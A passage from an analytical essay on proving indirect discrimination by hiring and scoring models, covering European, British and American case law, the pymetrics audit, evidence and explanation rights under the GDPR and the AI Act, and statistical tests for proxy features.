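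The European Union has since replaced "considerably smaller" with "particular disadvantage". In *Essop*, Lady Hale found it inconceivable that the later definitions were meant to narrow the protection. In *CHEZ* (2015), a case about electricity meters in a mainly Roma district of a Bulgarian town, the Court of Justice held that the disadvantage need not be especially serious. In *Naeem*, Muslim chaplains earned 94% of what Christian chaplains did, which was enough to show a disadvantage. A claimant may not need statistics if the effect is obvious, as with a minimum height requirement. The effect of a learned proxy is seldom obvious, so claimants will usually need statistics to show it. With 20 applicants of each sex, the gap is three people, and a European tribunal would probably be as reluctant as an American one to infer much from it.

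### Scores, rankings and smaller groups

Many models produce a score and leave the employer to choose the cut-off. There is no selection rate until the employer does so, and the choice can decide the result. Suppose that two groups' scores form bell curves of the same width, with the lower group's average 0.3 standard deviations below the other's. A cut-off that passes 84% of the higher group passes 76% of the lower, for an impact ratio of 0.90. If the cut-off passes 50% of the higher group, the ratio falls to 0.76. If it passes only the top 2% of that group, the ratio is below 0.5. The same model therefore complies with the four-fifths rule at the first cut-off and fails it at the other two.

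The claimant should therefore use the cut-off that the employer applied. If there was none and recruiters read down a ranked list, she has to find out how far they usually got and compare each group's chance of appearing above that point. Similarly, whether a "fair" rating from Workday's matching tool counts as success depends on what recruiters do with the people who get it. An auditor who compares average scores instead may find only a modest difference between groups even when there is a large one near the top, where the employer makes its choices.

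Disadvantage is harder to show for intersectional groups, such as Black women or older disabled men. A model may treat Black applicants as a whole and women as a whole reasonably well while rejecting most Black women. To detect this, an auditor has to split the data, which leaves fewer people in each group, as in the example with 20 women. Splitting also means more tests, and an auditor who tests twenty subgroups at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one false positive even if the model is fair to all of them.

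Courts may not recognise a group defined by two protected characteristics together. In *Parris* (2016), a gay man claimed that a pension rule discriminated against him on the combined grounds of age and sexual orientation. The Court of Justice held that the combination could not amount to discrimination if neither ground did so separately. American courts have disagreed on the question. Measuring the effect on combined groups is still useful, because an employer can fix a disadvantage even if no one could sue over it.

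### What pooled figures concealed at 156 employers

Bommasani and colleagues show how much the choice of pool matters in real data. They studied pymetrics, a vendor that assesses job applicants with online games meant to measure traits such as willingness to take risks, trust and planning ability. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in a role from random people in its own database. The vendor recommended applicants who scored above 0.5. The researchers' data cover about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The vendor could not edit or veto the research.

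When Bommasani and colleagues pooled all the applications, they found that the models had recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest impact ratio was about 0.90, well above four fifths. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier reported similarly reassuring results. But the American guidelines assess each job separately, and when Bommasani and colleagues did so, 10.6% of the positions with enough data showed adverse impact against Black applicants and 5.3% against Asian applicants. Those positions received about 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for these positions at the same rate as the most successful group, they would have made about 11,500 more recommendations for Black applicants and 29,300 more for Asian applicants.

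These figures allow for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without that correction, the share of positions with adverse impact against Black applicants rises to 17.6%. The researchers counted only applicants who had stated their race, about 40% of the total, and only positions with at least 30 such applicants. They expect this to understate the problem. But people who state their race may differ from those who don't, so the percentages could be too high or too low.

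The games contained no overt information about race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model before using it. The study doesn't show which features of people's play acted as proxies, or whether the models picked good employees. But it makes it hard to accept a vendor's combined figures as proof that its product is fair everywhere. Disparities that favour different groups in different jobs can cancel out, as they would if a model recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. Combining figures can also create a gap that exists in no single job, if one group applies more often for the jobs that reject most applicants.

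The researchers found a second effect, which ordinary disparity statistics would not show. Of the people who applied for ten positions through pymetrics, 4% received no recommendation, more than one would expect if the decisions were independent. Applicants could retake the games only after 330 days, so similar models scored them repeatedly on the same results. The researchers found no such excess in an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American firms. If a vendor's models share a proxy, it may hurt the same person's chances in one application after another, rather than only with a single employer.

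### *Essop* and the gap that nobody could explain

Neither the pymetrics researchers nor the applicants could say why the models recommended fewer Black candidates for some jobs. In Britain, under *Essop*, the applicants would not have to explain why in order to show that the group was put at a disadvantage.

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, required staff to pass a general test, the Core Skills Assessment, before it would consider them for promotion to certain grades. In 2010 a firm of occupational psychologists reported that the pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white rate, and that the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the rate for younger ones. Each gap had a one in a thousand probability of arising by chance. Nobody knew why the gaps existed. Forty-nine employees brought claims, and the parties chose six as test cases.

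The Home Office argued that the claimants had to prove why the practice put their group at a disadvantage. The Equality Act requires the practice to put the individual at the same disadvantage as the group, and the Home Office said that nobody could tell whether Mr Essop shared his group's disadvantage without knowing what caused it. The employment tribunal agreed, the Employment Appeal Tribunal disagreed, and the Court of Appeal sided with the Home Office.

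The Supreme Court found for the claimants. Lady Hale pointed out that no version of the definition since 1975 had asked claimants to explain why a practice affects their group. She gave the example of a job that requires a high chess grade. On average, women have achieved lower grades than men, and there is no accepted explanation for this, but the requirement would still disadvantage them. The Act requires a causal link between the practice and the disadvantage, for both the group and the individual. In *Essop* the disadvantage was failing the test. More members of the group failed it, and so did each claimant.

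The Home Office also worried that people who had failed for unrelated reasons would ride on the "coat tails" of those with a genuine grievance. Lady Hale answered that an employer can always show that a particular candidate failed because he did not prepare or because he turned up at the wrong place. The employer can also justify the test, and she saw no shame in having to do so. She sent the claims back to the tribunal without deciding whether the test was lawful.

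In *Naeem* the Prison Service made a narrower version of the argument. It accepted that the disadvantage had a known reason, the Muslim chaplains' shorter service, but said that this reason had nothing to do with being Muslim. The Court rejected this too. Lady Hale observed that nothing about being a woman requires someone to do most of the childcare, yet courts have long accepted that rules penalising career breaks disadvantage women. Mr Naeem still lost, because the tribunal had found the pay scale justified and the Supreme Court found no legal error in that finding.

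The two rulings remove what might have been the biggest obstacle to challenging an opaque model. The applicant in the invented example can rely on the figures of 300 women and 450 men without discovering whether the model rewards phrases that men use or the certificate that fewer women hold. Kim and Eisler make a similar argument about American law, which they say has always regulated opaque decisions by their outcomes, since nobody can observe a manager's thoughts either. The causal link is also easy to show when the model itself rejects people, but harder when it only advises, because the applicant would then need evidence that recruiters followed the advice. If she had left half the application form blank, the employer could argue that this was why she failed.

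### "Robust causality" in the United States

American housing law has become more demanding for claimants. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project*, a non-profit group complained that Texas awarded too many tax credits for low-income housing in mainly Black inner-city areas and too few in white suburbs. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, but it also told lower courts to apply a "robust causality requirement". A claimant must identify a policy and show that it caused the disparity, so that defendants are not held liable for "racial disparities they did not create". The Court feared that defendants would otherwise adopt racial quotas to protect themselves, which might be unconstitutional. It also doubted that a single decision about where to build would count as a policy.

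Lower courts disagree about how strictly to apply this requirement. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, is strict. According to Justia's summary of *Inclusive Communities Project, Inc. v. Lincoln Property Co* (2019), the court dismissed for lack of robust causation a case against apartment owners near Dallas who refused tenants with federal housing vouchers. Loyola University New Orleans' *Discriminatory Effect* says a claimant in that circuit must show either that a change in how the defendant enforced a policy caused the disparity, or that the policy made the minority the dominant group among those it affects. Morris-Sammons (2025), in *Pleading for Housing Justice*, objects that courts now analyse disparate impact as though segregation had no history.

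The strict reading would seriously hinder anyone challenging a learned proxy, because models learn patterns that already exist. If the women in the example more often lack the certificate, the employer can truthfully say it did not create that difference. The Prison Service's argument in *Naeem* was much the same, and it failed. The argument is also hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, where Duke Power had not caused the gap in schooling between Black and white North Carolinians. The Supreme Court relied on *Griggs* throughout its 2015 opinion, which suggests it did not mean to go as far as the Fifth Circuit has. Employment claims also have their own statutory test under Title VII.

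A federal court in Chicago applied the requirement to algorithms in a more forgiving way. Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, two Black homeowners, sued the insurer State Farm over delays in handling their claims for storm damage. Wynn's claim took about three months longer than that of a white neighbour with similar damage and the same insurer. The plaintiffs blamed software that flags possible fraud, and relied on a 2021 survey of about 800 State Farm customers in the Midwest:

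| Outcome | Black customers | White customers |
|---|---|---|
| Claim processed within a month | 30% | 39% |
| Asked for additional materials | 64% | 46% |
| One to three interactions with staff | 42% | 51% |

In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company* (2023), State Farm (2023) argued that the plaintiffs could not show robust causality because they had not said which algorithms they meant or how these were biased. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois let one of their claims under the Fair Housing Act proceed. Judge Virginia Kendall required a statistical disparity, a specific policy and a causal connection. The survey supplied the disparity, and the decision to automate claims processing was a specific enough policy. For causation, she accepted the plaintiffs' account of how machine-learning systems, and fraud detectors in particular, tend to pick up racial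 bias.

Kendall's ruling was generous to the plaintiffs. Only two of the three gaps met the usual 5% standard for significance, while the third was significant only at the 10% level, and the survey did not separate the software's work from that of human claims handlers. But Kendall was deciding only whether the allegations were plausible, and the plaintiffs could hardly have known more without access to State Farm's systems. In February 2024, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Huskey v. State Farm Fire & Casualty Company*, a magistrate judge remarked that neither the plaintiffs nor the court knew whether the alleged tools existed, and that State Farm "did not seem entirely sure". The parties were still exchanging evidence two years later.

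### When nobody recorded the groups

These calculations assume that someone knows each person's group. The employer in the invented example did not give applicants' sex to the model, but it could ask them or make a reasonable guess from their first names. Race is harder to determine. American lenders generally may not ask about it except for mortgages, so auditors estimate it.

The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It starts with census figures on how people with a given surname describe their race, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

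P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

The first term on the right is the share of people with that surname who belong to the group, and the second is the share of the group who live in that area. The sign ∝ means the analyst scales the results so that the probabilities for all groups add up to 1. If equal numbers of Black and white people have a surname, but Black Americans are ten times as likely as white Americans to live in this person's area, the odds that this person is Black rather than white are ten to one. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each racial group. It deliberately uses two features with high proxy capacity to measure discrimination.

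Its errors usually make a disparity look smaller. Suppose an auditor assigns everyone to their most likely group, and that 20% of the people labelled Black are really white and 10% of those labelled white are really Black. If these mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, the measured gap will be 1 − 0.2 − 0.1, or 70%, of the true one. Using the probabilities instead does not remove the problem. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, explains that such estimates pull a measured rate of group membership towards the average, so a strong proxy for race can appear to fall below the auditor's threshold. Sharma, who works for the lender Upstart, suggests lowering the threshold to compensate.

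But the errors are often related to the outcome. BISG tends to miss Black people living in mostly white suburbs, who may also have higher incomes and better credit. The Black applicants it does identify would then do worse than Black applicants in general, and the auditor would overstate the gap. Surnames that change on marriage cause further errors. BISG also does not estimate disability or age. Some researchers compare areas instead of people. *Price discrimination, algorithmic decision-making, and European non-discrimination law* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) cites a study which found that the tutoring company Princeton Review charged higher prices in neighbourhoods where many people of Asian descent lived. This is useful evidence about places, but it does not show who paid the higher prices.

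In Europe the main obstacle is data protection law. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of special categories of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so the invented employer could record applicants' sex for an audit under the ordinary rules. It would need an exception, such as explicit consent, to test for ethnic bias.

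Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 let providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring software, use special categories of personal data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They also had to restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties, and delete them once the bias was corrected. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, moves this permission to a new Article 4a and extends it to deployers and to systems that are not high-risk. The Commission's draft also weakened "strictly necessary" to "necessary", but the legislators restored the stricter wording in the 2026 negotiations.

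An employer that buys a hiring model can therefore test it for ethnic bias itself instead of relying on the vendor's figures. But the permission does not require the employer to share the results with a rejected applicant, and by the time she sues, the employer may have deleted the labels she would need to repeat the test.

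## Getting evidence and shifting the burden of proof

The applicant in the invented example knows only that the employer rejected her. She may not know that a model screened her CV, and the employer holds the records showing that 300 women and 450 men passed. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that indirect discrimination can remain hidden, which makes it difficult to present even an initial case. Trade secrets can add to the difficulty, according to *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025). European law helps her mainly by reducing what she must prove before the employer has to answer. Under American law, she must prove the disadvantage in full, but she can demand the employer's records once her lawsuit is under way.

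### When the burden moves to the defendant

Under the European Union's equality directives, a claimant must first establish a prima facie case, meaning facts from which a court may presume discrimination. The defendant must then prove that there was none. For indirect discrimination, *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023) describes the claimant's task as raising a reasonable suspicion that a disadvantage affects a protected group. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (2020) adds that the burden can shift when the link between the protected characteristic and the harm is merely probable, although national law decides exactly when.

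European employers have to prove justification in any case, so the presumption matters most when the parties dispute whether the disadvantage exists and whether it affected the claimant.

Britain has a similar rule in section 136 of the Equality Act 2010. If a court could find discrimination on the facts without any other explanation, it must do so unless the defendant proves otherwise. Title VII contains no such presumption, so an American claimant must prove the disparate impact outright.

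The two counts would probably be enough to establish a presumption of discrimination, because chance is such an unlikely explanation for the gap, but they are hard for the applicant to get. *Towards a Flexible Framework for Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) observes that discrimination law generally gives people no right to see the data or the model merely because they suspect discrimination, and that claimants often cannot show a statistical difference without that access.

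### Danfoss and the model its owner cannot explain

The Court of Justice dealt with a similar lack of information in a 1989 case about pay at the Danish manufacturer Danfoss. The company added individual supplements to basic pay, based partly on "mobility", training and seniority. A union sued on behalf of two women and showed that men in the women's wage groups earned 6.85% more on average. It said it could prove nothing further, because no woman could tell why she was paid differently from a man doing the same work.

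Úřad vlády ČR's *Judgment of the Court of 17 October 1989*, a Czech government summary, reports the Court's ruling that an employer must prove its pay practice is not discriminatory if the pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees. The Court reasoned that workers would otherwise have no effective protection. It had already condemned an opaque recruitment system in France because national courts could not supervise it.

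Danfoss presumably knew how it set its pay supplements. The owner of a learned model may not know why it scores people as it does, and might argue that it should not be penalised for failing to disclose reasons it never had. The Court's reasoning gives this argument little support, because workers are unprotected and judges cannot check the system whether the employer is hiding the reasons or does not know them. In a 1995 case about piecework at the porcelain maker Royal Copenhagen, the Court accepted that an employer may bear the burden of proof where the factors behind the rates for variable pay cannot be identified.

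Employers have a better argument based on the word "totally". An employer that publishes its model's inputs, training target and cut-off could argue that the model is only partly opaque. A court should then ask whether an outsider could use the published information to work out why women score lower. A list of the thousands of words the model uses would not be enough for that.

The greater difficulty for a job applicant is that *Danfoss* still requires figures for the group. The union had them because its members were on the payroll. It could also compare people doing the same work, whereas men and women who apply for a job may differ in their qualifications. An applicant must still show that a gap exists, although *Danfoss*, much like *Essop* in Britain, does not require her to explain it.

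The Court also considered how Danfoss could defend each criterion. The company could reward training, or adaptability to variable hours and places of work, if it showed that these mattered for employees' specific tasks. It needed no special justification for rewarding length of service, because experience generally helps people do their jobs better. But if "mobility" meant the quality of someone's work, and the criterion systematically disadvantaged women, the company could not justify it at all, because the Court found it inconceivable that women's work would generally be worse.

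An employer that cannot find out which criteria a learned model uses cannot go through them in this way, and would have to justify the score as a whole. The remark about quality is also awkward for a vendor that markets its score as a measure of candidates' general quality, although the applicants for one job may differ in ways that a company's established staff do not.

### A refusal to disclose

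Galina Meister was born in 1961, came from Russia and held a systems engineering degree that Germany recognised. The company Speech Design advertised for an experienced software developer, rejected her without an interview, then advertised again in similar terms and rejected her again, giving no reasons. She claimed discrimination on grounds of sex, age and ethnic origin but had no figures to support her claim. She asked the German courts to make the company produce the file of the person it had hired.

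In *Galina Meister v Speech Design Carrier Systems GmbH* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave Meister no right to that file. It had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier about a man who wanted details of the candidates chosen over him for an Irish university course. But in *Meister* it said that a refusal to give any access to information may be one of the facts from which a national court presumes discrimination. The German court could also consider that Speech Design did not dispute Meister's expertise and had still not interviewed her. National law may also allow claimants to rely on statistics.

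The help was limited in practice. The National Law Review reports that Germany's Federal Labour Court dismissed Meister's claim because the refusal alone could not establish a presumption of discrimination. *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* takes the more generous view that an employer's refusal to provide relevant information, for example in reply to a questionnaire, can be enough to shift the burden. Parliament abolished Britain's statutory questionnaire of this kind with effect from 2014.

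British courts have also been cautious about drawing conclusions from an employer's silence. In *Royal Mail Group v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than thirty other jobs with his employer. Royal Mail did not call as witnesses the managers who had rejected him. The Supreme Court held that the tribunal did not have to infer anything from their absence, and that the postman still had to prove the initial facts.

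*Meister* may be more useful in a case about a model than it was against Speech Design. Meister wanted another applicant's file, which contained personal information. The applicant in the invented example needs only the numbers of men and women who applied and passed. These identify nobody and the employer could count them quickly, so a refusal to provide them is harder to excuse. The applicant should ask for them in writing before she sues, preferably once she has some other evidence, since a court is unlikely to rely on the refusal alone.

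### The right to an explanation

Data protection law gives her a more direct route to evidence. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to a copy of the data an organisation holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. This second right mainly covers decisions made solely by automated means that significantly affect someone. The regulation's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example.

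In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, the Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be a decision based "solely" on automated processing, even if another company acts on the score. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a customer whom a bank then refused a loan. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave only an outline, citing trade secrecy, and said that it merely supplied information and the bank made the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that the ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Without this rule, the customer could have sought an explanation only from the bank, which did not know how the score worked. The same reasoning probably covers a hiring vendor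 whose scores recruiters usually follow, although an employer might produce evidence that its recruiters often overrule them.

In February 2025, the Court decided what the explanation must contain. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she could not afford it. When she asked why, the agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score showing very good credit standing, which contradicted the assessment the phone company had relied on.

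An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK needed the data about her that the agency had used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her on each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

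In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union confirmed a genuine right to an explanation. The organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. It might, for example, tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A formula or a detailed account of every step would not be intelligible enough. The complexity of the system does not excuse the organisation from explaining.

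An organisation that thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must still give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The Court ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

For the applicant in the example, such an explanation could show which of the two possible causes applied to her. The employer might have to tell her that she would have passed with the certificate, or by describing the same experience in different words. But she would not learn how other women fared. Several rejected applicants could compare their explanations, or a union could collect them. A court could also inspect the other applicants' results itself. However, *Dun & Bradstreet* concerned CK's access to her own data, and the Court did not say that she could use that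 access to investigate discrimination against a group.

The process can also be slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet owed CK a proper explanation, but more than five years later she was still trying to enforce that decision. British courts may take the 2025 judgment into account but do not have to follow it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote Britain's rules on automated decisions, but kept rights to information about significant decisions and to contest them.

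### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act will make it easier to discover that a model was involved in a decision. Article 26(11) requires deployers of high-risk systems to tell people when a system makes or helps make decisions about them. Article 86 entitles anyone significantly affected by such a decision to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right also applies when a person makes the decision with the system's help, so an employer could not avoid it by having a recruiter make the final decision.

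Applicants will have to wait for most of these rules to apply. The National Law Review reports that the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems used in employment from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Article 26(11) is one of the postponed rules. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to follow the Act's general start date, which European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) gives as 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and an employer could argue that nobody has to treat a hiring model as high-risk until the postponed rules apply.

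Article 77 gives equality bodies their own route to information. As amended, it lets authorities that enforce the right to non-discrimination obtain any information or documents created or maintained under the Act, if they need them for their work. They must request these from the market surveillance authority, which supervises AI systems on the market, rather than from the company. This power is currently of little use against hiring models because vendors do not yet have to write most of the documents an equality body would want.

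### Discovery in the United States

American claimants rely on discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side can demand evidence from the other. Under the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a party can obtain any material that is relevant to a claim or defence, proportionate to the needs of the case and not privileged. The applicant could ask for every applicant's data and results, the vendor's documentation and the employer's studies of whether the model works. She could also question managers under oath. The rules let parties test and sample what the other side holds, so her expert might be able to run the model on CVs she chooses. Trade secrets seldom block these requests entirely. Judges usually limit disclosure to the lawyers and experts and forbid them to pass the material on.

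This is far more than a European court would normally have to let her see under *Meister* or the GDPR, but she gets it late. Discovery usually begins only after she has filed suit, and the employer will first ask the judge to dismiss the case. She must therefore allege enough facts to make discrimination plausible while she still has almost no information. The homeowners who sued State Farm did this with a survey of customers, and Mobley with a long record of rejections. Discovery can also fail to produce the most useful evidence, as when Workday avoided handing over its bias tests, which were privileged, and its customers' applicant data. It is also expensive, particularly if experts have to reconstruct how a model worked several versions ago.

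### Pocornie and the exam software

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, has shown how a European claimant can shift the burden with very little information. Robin Pocornie, who is Black, was a master's student in bioinformatics at the Vrije Universiteit (VU) in Amsterdam during the pandemic. To sit exams at home, students had to use Proctorio, anti-cheating software that used a webcam to check for a face. Pocornie said it often failed to find hers, displaying "face not found" or "room too dark", and sometimes shut her out mid-exam.

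She had no effective way to examine the software. In its interim ruling of December 2022, the Institute relied on Court of Justice case law that lets a claimant in this position use more general evidence. Academic research showed that face detection software tends to work less well on people with darker skin, and both sides agreed that the software had sometimes given her trouble. According to the Human Rights Board's *First time presumption of algorithmic discrimination successfully substantiated* (2022), these facts together were enough to create a presumption of discrimination, which nobody had previously established for an algorithm.

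The university said Proctorio had told it that an outside study found no sign of discrimination, but the study was not public and the Institute could not check it. The university also said its login records showed nothing exceptional about Pocornie's difficulties, but it had not properly compared her with other students. The Institute gave it ten weeks to provide better evidence.

The Institute rejected the student's claim about the anti-cheating software in its final ruling, which NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) describes as non-binding. *VU didn’t discriminate with software, but they did with handling the complaint*, in the university's own newspaper, Ad Valvas, reports that VU had shown that her problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection and her glasses. However, the Institute found racial discrimination in the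 seven months that VU took to deal with her complaint, and the university apologised.

VU won by explaining what had happened to one student, so the result does not establish that Proctorio detects all faces equally well. The case is still encouraging for claimants, because general research on a type of software, combined with an undisputed personal experience, was enough to make the university produce evidence. This would be harder against a hiring model, because a rejected applicant usually receives only a rejection email, whereas Pocornie saw error messages that pointed to her face. Research on CV screening also shows that results vary widely between models and jobs, so an employer can more easily argue that a general study does not apply to its own model.

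### Outside tests of Meta's job adverts

Campaigners had much stronger evidence against Meta, because they could test its system themselves. In 2022 and 2023 the organisation Global Witness bought Facebook adverts for real jobs in several countries, including France and the Netherlands. It did not ask Facebook to favour either sex. Facebook's algorithm chose who saw each advert, and Facebook told Global Witness how many men and women had been shown it.

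MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that 90.9% of the people who saw adverts for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic, were men. For jobs such as preschool teacher, 78.6% were women. If Facebook had equal numbers of male and female users, a man would have been ten times as likely as a woman to see an advert for a stereotypically male job. The real proportions differ somewhat from country to country, but no plausible difference could explain such large gaps in opposite directions.

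Global Witness and the Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, took these figures to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights. On 18 February 2025, the Institute found that Meta had indirectly discriminated on grounds of sex against Facebook users in the Netherlands. Meta accepted that data on users' sex could be part of the algorithm, did not refute the suggestion that this could reinforce stereotypes, and failed to rebut the presumption of discrimination. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, the Institute thought that Meta should have monitored and adjusted its algorithm.

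This decision is one of the closest so far to the problem of learned proxies. No one at Meta needed to write a rule that mechanics should be men, because the algorithm learned from users' clicks. The Institute did not need to know exactly which signals the algorithm had used, because the test showed the effect and Meta did not adequately explain it.

In October 2025, France's Defender of Rights, an independent authority and the country's equality body, also found indirect discrimination on grounds of sex. Global Witness had filed the complaint with two French groups, the Fondation des Femmes and Femmes Ingénieures, and the French adverts were again the main evidence. The Defender recommended that Meta change how it distributes job adverts and gave the company three months to report on what it had done. Meta disputed the finding. Neither decision binds Meta as a court judgment would.

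Such a test is unusually easy to run on Facebook, because anyone can buy an advert and the platform reports who saw it. An outsider usually cannot query an employer's hiring model or see its results by sex. The nearest equivalent is to send matched fictitious applications, but this requires many vacancies or many applications to the same one, and a vendor may notice the applications and block them. Organisations with money and technical staff are much better placed to do this than a rejected applicant.

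### Bridges and the duty to check

In Britain, claimants can sometimes win against a public body without showing any disadvantage. Ed Bridges challenged South Wales Police over cameras that scanned the faces of passers-by and compared them with a watchlist. He relied partly on the public sector equality duty in section 149 of the Equality Act 2010, which requires public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination.

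His expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, explained that such software can make more mistakes with women or ethnic minorities if its developers trained it on too few of their faces. Jain could not say whether this had happened here, because the supplier, NEC, kept its training data confidential. An NEC employee said that the data contained roughly equal numbers of men and women and a wide range of ethnic groups. The police had looked at the system's false matches and seen no sign of bias. But the system almost immediately deleted the faces of people it did not match, so nobody knew how many people of each sex or ethnic group it had scanned, and without those totals nobody could calculate any group's error rate.

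The Court of Appeal ruled in August 2020 that the force had breached its duty because it had never tried to satisfy itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court did not find that the software was biased. The judges understood why NEC might want to protect its commercial secrets, but held that this did not help the police discharge a duty they could not delegate. They also held that having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it was not enough. Bridges also won on privacy grounds.

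The Dutch Institute, by contrast, did not fault VU for failing to test Proctorio in advance, because the university was under pressure from the pandemic and had relied on the supplier's information. South Wales Police had no such emergency, and British law specifically required the force to look into equality before acting. If the employer in the invented example were a British city council, the applicant could ask a court to declare that the council broke the law by never checking the model for bias, even if she had no figures on how women fared. A private company generally owes no such duty, so she would have to ask it for the figures.

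## Testing a model's inputs and outputs for proxies

After *Essop*, a British claimant does not have to explain the gap between 300 women and 450 men. But without knowing the cause, the employer can hardly defend the model and nobody can fix it. An auditor, who might be the employer's own analyst, a regulator or an expert witness, can learn a good deal by sending the model CVs and recording the scores, without examining its internals. Some tests also involve retraining the model, which requires the original training data.

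The auditor first measures how well a feature predicts an applicant's sex (proxy capacity), and then how much the model relies on that feature (proxy use).

### How much a feature reveals

Suppose the auditor notices that some CVs combine career gaps with part-time work:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| CVs with the pattern | 200 | 50 |
| CVs without it | 800 | 950 |

The quickest measure of capacity is correlation, which is 0 if there is no linear relationship and 1 if the match is perfect. Here it is 0.23, which looks weak. Correlation can also miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. If the youngest and oldest applicants were mostly women and the rest mostly men, the correlation between age and sex could be zero. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022) cites a narrower definition from lending, under which a variable is a proxy if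 it still correlates with race after the analyst has removed whatever the fundamentals of credit risk explain. That builds part of the lender's justification into the measurement, because somebody has to decide what counts as fundamental.

Mutual information captures relationships of any shape. It measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, in units called bits:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂[ p(x,y) ÷ (p(x) p(y)) ]

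Here *x* is whether a CV has the pattern, *y* is the applicant's sex, and the sum covers the four cells of the table. With equal numbers of women and men, an auditor who knows nothing about a CV has one bit of uncertainty about the applicant's sex, the same as for a coin toss. If the CV has the pattern, the chance that the applicant is a woman is 200 out of 250, or 0.8, and the uncertainty falls to 0.72 bits. But only one CV in eight has the pattern, and the uncertainty hardly changes for the other seven, so the average reduction is about 0.04 bits.

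Mutual information is an average over all of a feature's values, so it can be low even when one value is a strong proxy. In the census data, the relationship entry "Husband" identifies men almost perfectly. Yet Weerts and colleagues found mutual information of only 0.271 nats (about 0.39 bits) between sex and the whole relationship column, because other entries, such as "Not-in-family", are weak predictors of sex. They recommend looking at the table of counts as well as the score.

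Swisher's proposed legal test also uses mutual information, but applies it to the model's output rather than an input. The test would presume a model discriminatory if the mutual information between its decisions and a protected characteristic exceeded a ceiling, for instance 0.1 bits. In Swisher's illustration, a model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants, which gives a mutual information of 0.278 bits.

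The invented model's decisions carry only about 0.017 bits about sex, well below Swisher's example threshold of 0.1 bits, even though its impact ratio of 0.67 fails the four-fifths rule. With 300 women passing, the model could pass about 670 men before it reached 0.1 bits. At these selection rates, an impact ratio of four fifths corresponds to about 0.005 bits. Swisher concedes that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary and offers 0.1 only as an example, but a legislature that adopted it would protect applicants less than the 1978 guidelines do. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) proposes that courts compare tools and prefer the one with the weakest total "proxy power", leaving lawmakers to develop caps as they learn more. This approach postpones the choice of a number, but it requires someone to find other tools to compare.

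### The distributional test

Sharma proposed a test in November 2026 that looks for a feature's most revealing value instead of taking an average. The auditor divides the feature's values into regions, works out what share of the people in each region belong to the group, and compares the highest share with a threshold:

T = Bπ ÷ (1 − π + Bπ)

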